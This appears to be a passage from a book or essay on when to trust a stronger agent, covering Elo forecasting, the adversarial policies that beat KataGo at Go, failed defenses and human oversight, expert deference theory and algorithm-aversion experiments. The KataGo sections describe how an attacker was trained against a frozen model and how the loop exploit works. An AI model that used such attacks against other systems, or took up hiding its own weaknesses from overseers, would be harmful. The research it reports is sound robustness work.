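Most people who use a chess engine (a program that analyzes positions and chooses moves) know little or nothing about its design. They trust it because it has a record of winning. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, understood how their program chose its moves.

The makers of modern engines understand less of what their programs do than Deep Blue's makers did. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, evaluates positions with a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted by training. Its developers say they trained networks for version 18, released in 2026, on more than 100 billion positions that another engine had evaluated. Nobody can read such a network term by term, as Hsu could read his evaluation function. To decide whether a changed version should replace the current one, the developers rely almost entirely on the score when the two play each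 other, often over tens of thousands of games.

Chess players summarize such records with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ in one game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 750 points is roughly what people quote between the best engines and the best humans, although engines earn their ratings mostly against each other and the two scales do not quite match. For the stronger player,

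$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-750/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.0133} \approx 0.987$$

In a match of 100 games, the engine should score about 98.7 points. Some of those points may come from draws, so its chance of winning each game may be slightly below 98.7%.

After each game, the ratings change according to how surprising the result was. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which used Elo ratings to compare models that play the board game Go, gives the usual rule:

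$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A^{\text{old}} + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is the actual score and $K$ sets how much a single game can change the rating. With $K = 32$, as in that comparison, a player who is 750 points ahead gains only 0.4 points for a win but loses almost 32 for a defeat. An inflated rating therefore soon falls if the player keeps meeting opponents who can win.

Neither formula requires any knowledge of chess. Someone who doesn't know how a knight moves could use them to forecast the result of the match but couldn't predict either side's moves, which makes this a quantitative example of Vingean uncertainty.

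### What makes chess easy

The forecast works so well partly because chess is an unusually favorable case. The goal is complete and never changes, so no one has to check whether the engine has the right goal or has kept it. Engines have played millions of games, and the rules determine the result of each one, so no one has to judge it. A chess engine also has no motive to deceive its user, so experimenters who want to study deception in chess have to add dishonest advisers themselves. Failure also does little harm, because an engine that loses a thousand test games has only used some electricity, and its developers learn something about it from the losses.

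People can trust chess and Go programs in large part because losing a game does little harm, which lets the programs build a long record of results. Nobody could collect ten thousand results for a kind of decision where a single mistake might be catastrophic.

Strong engines still misjudge some positions. The best-known examples are fortresses, where the side that is behind builds a barrier the other side can never break. In a simple one, a lone king sits in the corner in front of a pawn on the edge of the board. The opponent has only a king, that pawn, and a bishop that moves on the wrong color to drive the lone king out, so the game is a draw. An engine with no special knowledge of this ending will count the extra bishop and pawn and report a large advantage. However far it searches, it may find only positions with the same extra material. Programmers fixed this case long ago, but engines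 can still misjudge fortresses with more pieces, where a person can often see at once that neither side can make progress.

People use this kind of knowledge in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows them to use engines. A good player chooses which lines deserve a long search, compares several engines and distrusts an advantage that hasn't grown for thirty moves. It is hard to say how much this adds, but nearly all games between leading correspondence players are now draws, which suggests that the engines' play rarely needs much human correction.

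A chess player can usually trust a strong engine and watch for a few kinds of position in which it tends to go wrong. This works because people have found those weaknesses. But in Go, a program far stronger than any human had a weakness that its users had not found in years of play.

### KataGo and the player that beat it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. Players may pass, and the game ends when both do.

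David Wu's program KataGo, released in 2019, became the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned mainly by playing more than 50 million games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo uses these to guide a search through possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits per move make its play stronger. Beyond about 128 visits per move, KataGo played better than any human.

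Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo without imitating it. They trained it first against early, weak versions, then against stronger ones that searched more. While choosing a move, the adversary could also use KataGo's network to predict the reply. This does not contradict Vinge's principle, because the adversary could run a copy of its opponent.

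The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass at the wrong moment. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its final move, and its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points. KataGo won three of those games. Training this adversary took well under 1% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

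The researchers easily fixed this weakness by adding a rule that KataGo could not pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the first adversary then lost every game. (The rule created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a certain corner loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, and the patched program could not.) Some of the team then doubted that they would find anything else, and they considered giving up.

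Instead they repeated the training against the patched program and got a much better adversary. Against the original KataGo, it won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search. It won 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which made KataGo far stronger than the best humans. It still won 41 of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 36 of 50 at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

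The adversary was nevertheless bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Elo ratings cannot describe a player like this. A 97.3% score would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, and so far above every human, but its other results would rate it as a beginner. Each player gets a single number, on the assumption that someone who beats a strong player will also beat the players that the strong player beats. Wang and colleagues made the same assumption when they estimated KataGo's strength. They started from ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against top professionals, and worked through a chain of matches between programs. At one link in the chain, KataGo without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older version of itself with search,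 which they counted as a gap of about 823 points.

The assumption is probably good enough for ordinary players, but a long chain of matches between similar programs may exaggerate how far ahead of people they are. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the leading human player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two stones, apparently without any trick. Some people who followed the program closely had thought its lead was much larger.

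### How the weakness works

The adversary starts by building a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group, as a good player might, and its own stones end up joined in a loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from the outside while KataGo takes most of the rest of the board. For a long time KataGo could save the loop with an obvious move, such as capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until escape is impossible. It then loses the whole loop and therefore the game.

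A person who has played Go for a few months might find the saving move. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Wu hypothesizes that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to neighboring stone. In a loop, the information returns to where it started, and the network can't detect that it has already counted those liberties, so it counts them again and rates the group as very safe. This hypothesis fits what happened when the researchers altered single stones to break a loop. The true situation on the board hardly changed, but many versions of KataGo evaluated it completely differently. The biggest differences inside the network appeared in a few places in one of its later layers, and training KataGo on loops changed the same places.

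Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo unaffiliated with the researchers. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people used the method against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code and network are not public.

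With unlimited search, KataGo's method would play perfectly, and idealized forms of learning by self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Neither result applies to the amount of search or training that is feasible in practice. Researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and let it search each with a billion visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

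### Why the record looked so good

By 2022, enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as an opponent and a source of advice for three years. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the loop in that time.

Loops of this kind are rare in ordinary games. To produce one, the adversary plays poor moves from the beginning and gives up most of the board, which a player trying to win by good play has no reason to do. KataGo's training games did not expose the weakness either, because KataGo played against itself and both sides misjudged loops in the same way, so neither could exploit the other's error. The later experiments found the same weakness in a different type of network, which also points to self-play as a likely cause.

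The arithmetic of averages hides the rest. Let $f$ be the fraction of games in which a certain kind of position decides the result. Let $q$ be the program's average score in those games and $p$ its average score in all the others. Its overall score is

$$(1-f)\,p + f\,q$$

Suppose loops decide one ordinary game in 10,000 and the program always loses those games. Its record would show about one extra defeat in 10,000 games, which people would probably miss or put down to chance. But an opponent who can steer the game controls $f$, the share of games that loops decide. When $f$ is close to 1, the program's overall score is close to $q$, its score in those games, however high its score $p$ is in other games.

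KataGo's record therefore remained an accurate measure of how well it did on the mix of positions produced by opponents who played normally. A user who took it as a measure of how well KataGo would do against anyone was assuming something that the games could not test.

KataGo was trying to win, in the same sense as Deep Blue, throughout the games it lost to a beginner, so its goal was not at fault. Its designer understood the search and the training thoroughly, but he could not tell from them what the network had learned about loops. He had dealt with earlier weaknesses much as Deep Blue's designers had, with repairs that work when somebody knows about the weakness. When networks misread ladders, a long chain of forced captures that beginners learn early, he gave KataGo a separate hand-written routine for ladders. When they misplayed certain complicated openings, he added those openings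 to the training.

### Attempts to remove it

Wu began to repair this flaw in December 2022. He selected positions with loops by hand, and KataGo started a small share of its training games from them, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version that used 1,600 visits per move. The researchers then trained their adversary further against the new versions. Using a slightly different loop, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

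Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and tried two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that relies less on passing information between neighboring points. The new program won two games out of three against professionals. Every defended program lost many games to a newly trained adversary.

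| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on loops | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same program | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more loops | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same program | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
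| Same program | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defenses meant that attacks took more compute, and more search usually helped. Defending against one fixed attack took little compute, and after the nine rounds KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. But the next adversary could win just by changing the loop's size or shape, or the stones inside it, which a human would recognize as the same trick. The networks seem to have learned particular loops rather than the general idea, despite having seen very large numbers of examples.

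One new adversary, which used no loop, got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones as if it could take one back, though the rule against repeating an earlier board made the recapture illegal. One of the network's inputs marks the moves that rule forbids. *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI's account of the work, calls the gift inexplicable. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

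Tseng and colleagues also measured how often their own program lost to the original adversary during training. It lost more often as it became stronger, and so did a program with KataGo's usual type of network that they trained for comparison. Engine developers generally approve a new version because it beats the last one. Someone using that test would have approved every version while the weakness got worse.

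A different type of network could still help. Tseng and colleagues mention another team's program that combines transformers with KataGo's usual type of network. It resisted loops better than the usual type alone, but not completely. KataGo's developers added experimental support for training transformers in 2026. The 2024 results give little reason to expect this to remove the weakness unless the training changes too.

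The attackers had unusual advantages. They trained against a copy of KataGo that stayed the same, and their best early adversary needed about a million games. An agent that kept learning and gave nobody a copy would be much harder to attack this way. Those protections help less when an agent enters situations that its record does not cover, since a change of circumstances can raise $f$ without anyone trying to. Keeping a program secret is also limited protection when several programs share a weakness. FineArt's opponents could learn the trick from KataGo, which anyone could download.

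### Knowing when to overrule a stronger player

Someone who endorses a stronger player gives up the option of overruling it, so it matters whether overruling it would ever help. Tseng and colleagues turn this into a standard called human robustness. A program is human-robust if an all-knowing observer, who may hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill at any point, can never reliably get a much better result by doing so. The person has no hindsight and plays what seems best. None of the programs they tested came close to meeting the standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the surrounded stones almost every time.

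A real supervisor has no such observer to tell them when to step in. KataGo's own confidence doesn't help, because it stays high until it is too late. The supervisor also can't overrule every move that looks wrong, because most of those moves are good and overruling them all would throw away most of KataGo's strength. People who use KataGo today can watch for loops because Wang and colleagues went looking for a way to make it lose. Before that, even a careful user who had studied KataGo's whole record would have had no reason to watch for them.

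## Experts whose reasoning a layperson cannot follow

A patient whose heart specialist recommends an operation cannot follow the specialist's reasoning, and a second specialist may recommend tablets instead. The patient may never find out whether the advice was good, whereas anyone who plays against a chess engine can see who won. He might have recovered without the operation, or got worse even though it was the right choice. Most people would still think it more sensible for him to follow one of the specialists than to work out a treatment himself.

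### Relying on someone else's reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. He could look into any one of them, but life is too short to look into them all. He argues that a person B can have good reasons to believe something if B has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it, even if B cannot repeat, judge or understand A's research. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

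Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who examined millions of photographs to find 47 events involving a rare kind of particle. Collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years. Many authors would not have known how their colleagues reached a given number in the paper.

B's step from "A has good reasons" to "it is true" looks like the one that a proof-based agent cannot make because of Löb's theorem. Hardwig can allow it because he accepts that B will sometimes be misled and that even the best experts may be wrong. He also holds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, which rules out Fallenstein's endless line of thesis advisors.

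Hardwig argues that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's belief, because the case for that belief is no stronger once the layperson discovers that the expert has looked into it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim but agrees that experts depend on one another. Almassi's view seems more natural in the case of a patient. If specialists recommend an operation more often when it would help than when it would not, a recommendation should make the patient more confident that it will help.

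Hardwig's advice to the patient is strict. He may raise objections, but only the specialist can judge whether they matter. If the specialists disagree, he should not diagnose himself, even after some reading. He can ask other doctors who the best cardiologist is, although this only means relying on more experts. If the best cardiologists disagree too, Hardwig thinks he must either suspend judgment or choose on some basis that is not rational. (Whether patients really do follow better advice is a separate question, for experiments.)

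### What the patient can check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that the patient could often do better than this. Even without the specialists' reasons, the patient may have his own reasons to think one specialist knows more than the other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the patient might use: the arguments each specialist gives, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

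Suppose the two specialists argue in front of the patient. He cannot tell whether what they say about his arteries is true, but he may notice that the surgeon answers every objection and her opponent answers none of hers. Goldman counts this as inconclusive evidence that she knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because people can rehearse them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He suspects that disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good replies. An unexpected question in the consulting room may be a slightly better test than a public debate, but the patient still cannot tell whether a fluent answer is correct.

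Interests are easier to check. The patient can ask whether the surgeon earns more if she operates. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Hardwig observes that bias matters more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments. But checking interests doesn't help the patient choose if both specialists have something to gain, and he will probably miss a bias that everyone in the field shares. A specialist with no reason to mislead him may still be bad at her job.

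Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A certificate is therefore no more reliable than those methods. He mentions Robyn Dawes's argument that the expertise of mental health professionals was doubtful despite the profession's respect for credentials. Mizrahi goes much further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. If this were true of cardiologists, the patient would have little reason to defer to them. It cannot be true of every field, since novices do not predict eclipses or repair heart valves.

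### When experts agree

If a second specialist also recommends the operation, the patient will probably feel more confident. Goldman uses probability theory to work out when he should. Let $H$ be the claim that the operation will help, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the first and second specialists' recommendations. The two together multiply the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

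The second fraction measures what the second opinion adds. It is greater than 1 only if the second specialist is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose the patient starts with even odds, and the first specialist recommends the operation to 80% of the patients it would help and 20% of those it would not. Her recommendation raises his confidence to 80%. The effect of a second recommendation depends on how the second specialist reached it:

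| Second specialist | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Patient's confidence after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges separately, equally well | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Partly influenced by the first | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Repeats whatever the first says | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Agrees at random | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Goldman's example of the third case is a guru with slavish followers. Agreement from a thousand followers adds no evidence for the guru's opinion, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru. A second specialist's agreement does add evidence if she might have caught the first one's mistakes, by running her own tests or looking for flaws in the reasoning.

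Experts can make the same mistakes without copying each other, since people in the same field often learn from the same sources. The Go programs KataGo and FineArt came from different developers, but both misjudged loops of stones. A player would have learned little from their agreement about a loop. So when experts disagree, the larger group does not always deserve more confidence. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on a few opinion leaders.

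Levy doubts that a novice can tell how independent the experts are. Scientists constantly have to rely on each other, as Hardwig's physicists did, and it takes knowledge of a field to recognize when they do so too much. People who reject climate science exploit this difficulty when they dismiss the consensus as groupthink. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that thinking for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for experts. If they lived up to it, their agreement would be better evidence, but a layperson would still have to find out whether they had.

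### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. Novices who cannot judge an expert's answer when it is given may be able to check it later. Ordinary people today cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see. If the same person keeps making correct predictions of this kind, novices can infer that she has special knowledge without learning any astronomy.

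A patient may not know which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure him, but he can notice that he is getting better. A doctor who repeatedly picks one that works is unlikely to be guessing. Once laypeople have tested some experts this way, those experts can train others and vouch for them, which makes credentials and agreement among experts more useful.

This is also the best answer to Levy's broader objection that people can only use Goldman's criteria to extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Someone watching an eclipse does not need to trust astronomers to see that they predicted it correctly. Medicine is rarely so simple because, as Goldman acknowledges, a treatment works only if patients recover faster than they would have without it, and the patient usually has to trust whoever makes that comparison. A surgeon who turns away difficult cases will also have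 a better record than an equally good surgeon who accepts them.

Specialists often give probabilities, which are harder to check. If a specialist says a treatment has a 90% chance of working and it fails, she may still have been right. Her forecasts are calibrated if the treatments she gives a 90% chance work 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Even with 50 forecasts of 90%, luck could easily move the success rate five percentage points either way. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. A specialist who quoted the average success rate to every patient would be calibrated, but she would not help anyone decide whether to have the treatment.

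### Total trust

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that you defer to an expert when you would rather let her opinions settle your decisions than rely on your own, as if giving her power of attorney. They ask what you must believe about the expert for this to make sense.

Let $E_\pi(X)$ be the patient's estimate of some quantity $X$, such as the years of life he would gain from an operation. An estimate here is an average over the possibilities, weighted by probability. Let $E(X)$ be the expert's estimate, which the patient does not know. He totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

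$$E_\pi\bigl(X \mid E(X) \ge t\bigr) \ge t$$

If he learned only that the expert's estimate was at least five years, his own estimate would be at least five years. The condition covers every quantity, including $-X$, so if he learned only that her estimate was at most five years, his own would be at most five.

Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust is equivalent to a condition about decisions. Let $S$ be the strategy of taking whatever option the expert's probabilities recommend. The patient totally trusts the expert if and only if, for every finite set of options and every option $O$ in it,

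$$E_\pi(S) \ge E_\pi(O)$$

He expects to do at least as well by letting her opinions decide as by choosing any fixed option himself.

The proof is short when there are only two options. Suppose a treatment is worth taking when its chance of success is above $t$. Measure its benefits so that success gains the patient $1-t$, failure costs him $t$, and refusing the treatment counts as 0. If the chance of success is $p$, the treatment is worth

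$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

Let $P$ be the specialist's probability that it will work. She will choose the treatment when $P \ge t$. Compared with always refusing it, leaving the decision to her gains the patient

$$\pi(P \ge t)\,\bigl[\pi(\text{works} \mid P \ge t) - t\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ stands for the patient's own probabilities. Total trust ensures that the bracket is not negative. Compared with always taking the treatment, he gains

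$$\pi(P < t)\,\bigl[t - \pi(\text{works} \mid P < t)\bigr]$$

which is not negative either. Neither calculation requires him to predict what she will choose. He only needs a view of how her opinions relate to the truth, which is the kind of belief that Vinge's principle leaves available.

Trusting an expert about yes-or-no questions is not enough for more complicated decisions. Dorst and colleagues describe a case with three possibilities, which we can imagine as diseases. The patient gives them probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. With treatment, he would gain 29 units if he has the first disease, but lose 3 if he has the second and 13 if he has the third, so he expects to lose 0.26 units by taking it. The expert might hold any of three sets of opinions, all of which favor the treatment. He should therefore refuse to let her decide, even though he would follow her in becoming more or less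 confident of any statement about which disease he has. So total trust has to cover quantities such as the overall benefit of a treatment.

Total trust describes what a trustor expects, which may be wrong. Someone who used KataGo in 2021 could have totally trusted it about every position in Go, and would have been wrong about positions with loops. Much of the evidence on Goldman's list could support total trust, but a track record covers only some of the quantities that total trust includes.

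### An expert who doubts herself

Under an older principle, which philosophers call Reflection, you should adopt the expert's opinions once you learn them. The principle fails if the expert is unsure whether her own opinions are the ones to trust.

Suppose a patient thinks he is equally likely to have disease A or disease B, and he wants to follow whoever reads his test results correctly. The correct reading is 90% confidence in A if he has A, and 80% confidence in B if he has B. A specialist who is 90% confident in A therefore thinks there is a 10% chance that he has B and her reading is incorrect.

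Reflection fails in this case. If the patient learned that the correct reading made A 90% likely, Reflection would require him to be 90% confident of A, but he should be certain, because he knows that this is the correct reading only if he has A. He still has every reason to defer to the correct reading, because it gives whichever disease he has a probability of at least 80%, while he gives it only 50%. If one drug cures A and another cures B, he cannot predict which a correct reader would prescribe, but he can be sure that it would be the right one.

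Under a weaker principle, the patient adopts the opinions the expert would have if she learned that her reading was correct. This allows for self-doubt but rules out too few experts. Suppose the reading taken to be correct makes A only 20% likely when the patient has A, and B only 20% likely when he has B. A specialist who learned that her reading was the correct one could still work out which disease he had, so the principle is satisfied. But if she simply acted on her reading, she would prescribe the wrong drug every time, so total trust rules her out.

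So an expert does not have to be certain of her own reliability to deserve total trust. This is promising for the problem of successors, since Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from proving that its own reasoning is sound. However, Dorst and colleagues consider only finitely many possibilities and keep the standard theory's assumption of logically perfect reasoners. (A similar result holds for logical inductors, idealized reasoners that give probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.)

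### A specialist who is overconfident

Suppose a specialist's patients know from her record that when she gives a treatment a 90% chance of working, it works 85% of the time. Her forecasts of 90% are not calibrated, but for most decisions the error makes no difference:

| Treatment is worth taking above | Choice at 90% | Choice at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Take it | Take it |
| 80% | Take it | Take it |
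| 87% | Take it | Refuse it |
| 95% | Refuse it | Refuse it |

In the third case, suppose the patient gains 13 units if the treatment succeeds and loses 87 if it fails. The specialist thinks the treatment is worth $0.90 \times 13 - 0.10 \times 87 = 3$ units, but it is actually worth $0.85 \times 13 - 0.15 \times 87 = -2$. If 90% is the highest figure she ever gives, total trust fails, because treatments she gives at least a 90% chance work only 85% of the time. A patient who had to choose in advance whether to let her decide on this treatment would do better to refuse it.

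If she sometimes gives higher figures, the patient may be able to trust her after all. *Local Trust*, an essay explaining the theory, gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice. It rains on only 70% of the days when Alice says 75%. But she sometimes says 100% and is always right when she does, so it rains on 75% of the days when she says 75% or more. You would do at least as well letting her decide any bet on rain as choosing for yourself before hearing her forecast.

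Suppose the specialist says 100% in one third of the cases where she says 90% or more, and is always right in those cases, while the treatments in the other two thirds work 85% of the time. Then the treatments she rates at 90% or more work $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 100\% + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 85\% = 90\%$ of the time. If her lower forecasts are sound, patients can totally trust her about whether treatments will work. Letting her decide about the treatment that is worth taking only if its chance of working is above 87% now gains 3 units on average whenever she says 90% or more.

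A patient who hears the doctor say 90% should still refuse that treatment, because he knows the real figure is 85%. Total trust is a comparison between letting her decide and choosing before hearing her opinion. Listening first, then correcting for her overconfidence, is better than either. An agent that endorses a successor gives up this option.

The specialist in this example has earned trust only about whether treatments will work. If she were certain that her own opinions were the ones to trust, totally trusting her on every question would amount to Reflection, and the patient would have to adopt her 90% confidence exactly.

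### Whose values count

The gains and losses in the theorem are the patient's. He adopts the expert's probabilities, but $S$ makes the choice that is best by the patient's values. A real specialist makes recommendations according to her own values unless she sets them aside.

Suppose a specialist's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but she thinks a treatment is worth taking whenever it has more than a 60% chance of working. The patient, who dreads its side effects, would want at least 87%. When she correctly puts the chance at 70% and goes ahead, he loses 17 units on average, and better forecasts would not prevent that loss.

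According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a trustworthy person must be committed as well as competent, but philosophers disagree about whether this commitment has to come from goodwill. Some think that goodwill is not enough and that trust also involves an expectation of shared values, since a kind person may act on values that you reject. The specialist who operates at 70% might sincerely want the best for her patient. (A government that leaves interest rates to a central bank also has to consider whether the two want the same things.)

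Delegation can be worthwhile even when values don't match exactly. If the specialist's threshold were 85%, she would make the wrong choice for this patient only when the chance of success was between 85% and 87%, and he would lose at most 2 units each time. Her better knowledge of all the other cases could easily make up for that. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that deciding whether to delegate to an AI system means weighing such differences against other considerations.

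The patient can also tell the specialist that he wants the treatment only if its chance of success is above 87%. That works because he can state what he wants from this decision as a single number. The theorem covers every decision, including ones he has never thought about, and for those he would have to rely on her to know what he would want.

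## Experiments on when people follow a better adviser

Goldman's criteria and total trust describe when it would be wise to follow an expert. Psychologists can measure whether people actually do so. In an experiment they know the right answers, so they can compare how much people trust an adviser with how much trust the adviser deserves. The two match rather poorly, even when the adviser is honest, which makes human habits of trust a less promising model for an agent choosing a successor.

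### Seeing a better forecaster make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people play admissions officers at a business school. Participants saw real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model used the same details to predict the same outcome. In a practice round of 15 applicants, some participants learned how accurate their own forecasts were, some how accurate the model's were, and some both, while a control group skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast close enough to the truth.

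The model was the better bet in every group. Four more studies, with a total of about 2,000 people, varied the set-up. In two of them, people guessed how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters' results saw the model do better. People who had seen the model's results were still less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen the model do better, although in the smaller airline study that difference could have been chance. Seeing the model's results also made people less likely to bet on it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so they weren't only defending their own.

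In the larger airline study, participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right:

| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen no results | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected by people who had seen both sets of results | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People had expected far too much of the model, so it was reasonable for them to think less of it after seeing its results. But they had also expected too much of themselves, and after seeing both sets of results they still thought the model would be exactly right nearly twice as often as they would. Many bet on themselves anyway. Among people who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

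Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That might be a good reason to prefer a person for a long job, but in the business-school studies nobody got feedback on the paid forecasts, so nobody could learn from mistakes in them.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly.

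### Preferring a program that nobody has watched

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite tendency. They gave people advice and measured how far each person moved towards it:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight people give to advice runs from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the correct answer. People who thought an algorithm had produced the figure gave it a weight of 0.45 on average, while people who thought it came from other participants gave it 0.30. People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they forecast the pop charts and when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another.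 Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

Both findings can be right, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen no results also either preferred the model or were about evenly split. People's choices also depend on who the alternative is. When Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

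According to *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, people's aversion to algorithms disappears as they see the AI make smaller errors or the human make larger ones. In the experiments in *In Praise of Computation* (2025), participants split about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of situations. Learning something about the algorithm shifted many of them towards it but did not change many others' preferences.

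So people do respond to evidence of reliability, but even those who prefer an algorithm tend to use it too little. Suppose your errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an adviser's have variance $\tau^2$, that neither of you tends to guess too high or too low, and that your errors are unrelated. Your final estimate will be most accurate if you give the advice a weight of

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

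A random stranger is about as good as you are, so $w^*$ is one half. Averaging the guesses of 314 strangers divides the variance by 314, which makes $w^*$ equal to 314/315. Logg and colleagues gave 671 people one kind of advice or the other and explained where it came from. The last two columns apply the formula's assumptions to the weights:

| Source of the advice | Best weight | Average weight people gave | Error left at best weight | Error left at actual weight |
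|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random person | 50% | 24% | 71% | 80% |
| Algorithm averaging 314 people | 99.7% | 34% | 6% | 66% |

The 6% figure is too optimistic because people looking at the same photograph will make some of the same errors, but the gap is still very large. People should have given the algorithm's advice about twice as much weight as a stranger's guess, and they gave it about 1.4 times as much.

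Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. The professionals gave advice less weight than the public did, and when it came from an algorithm, they ended up less accurate. Under the formula, a good forecaster has some reason to discount advice, but these results suggest that the professionals discounted it too much. However, the comparison used only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

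### Having the last word

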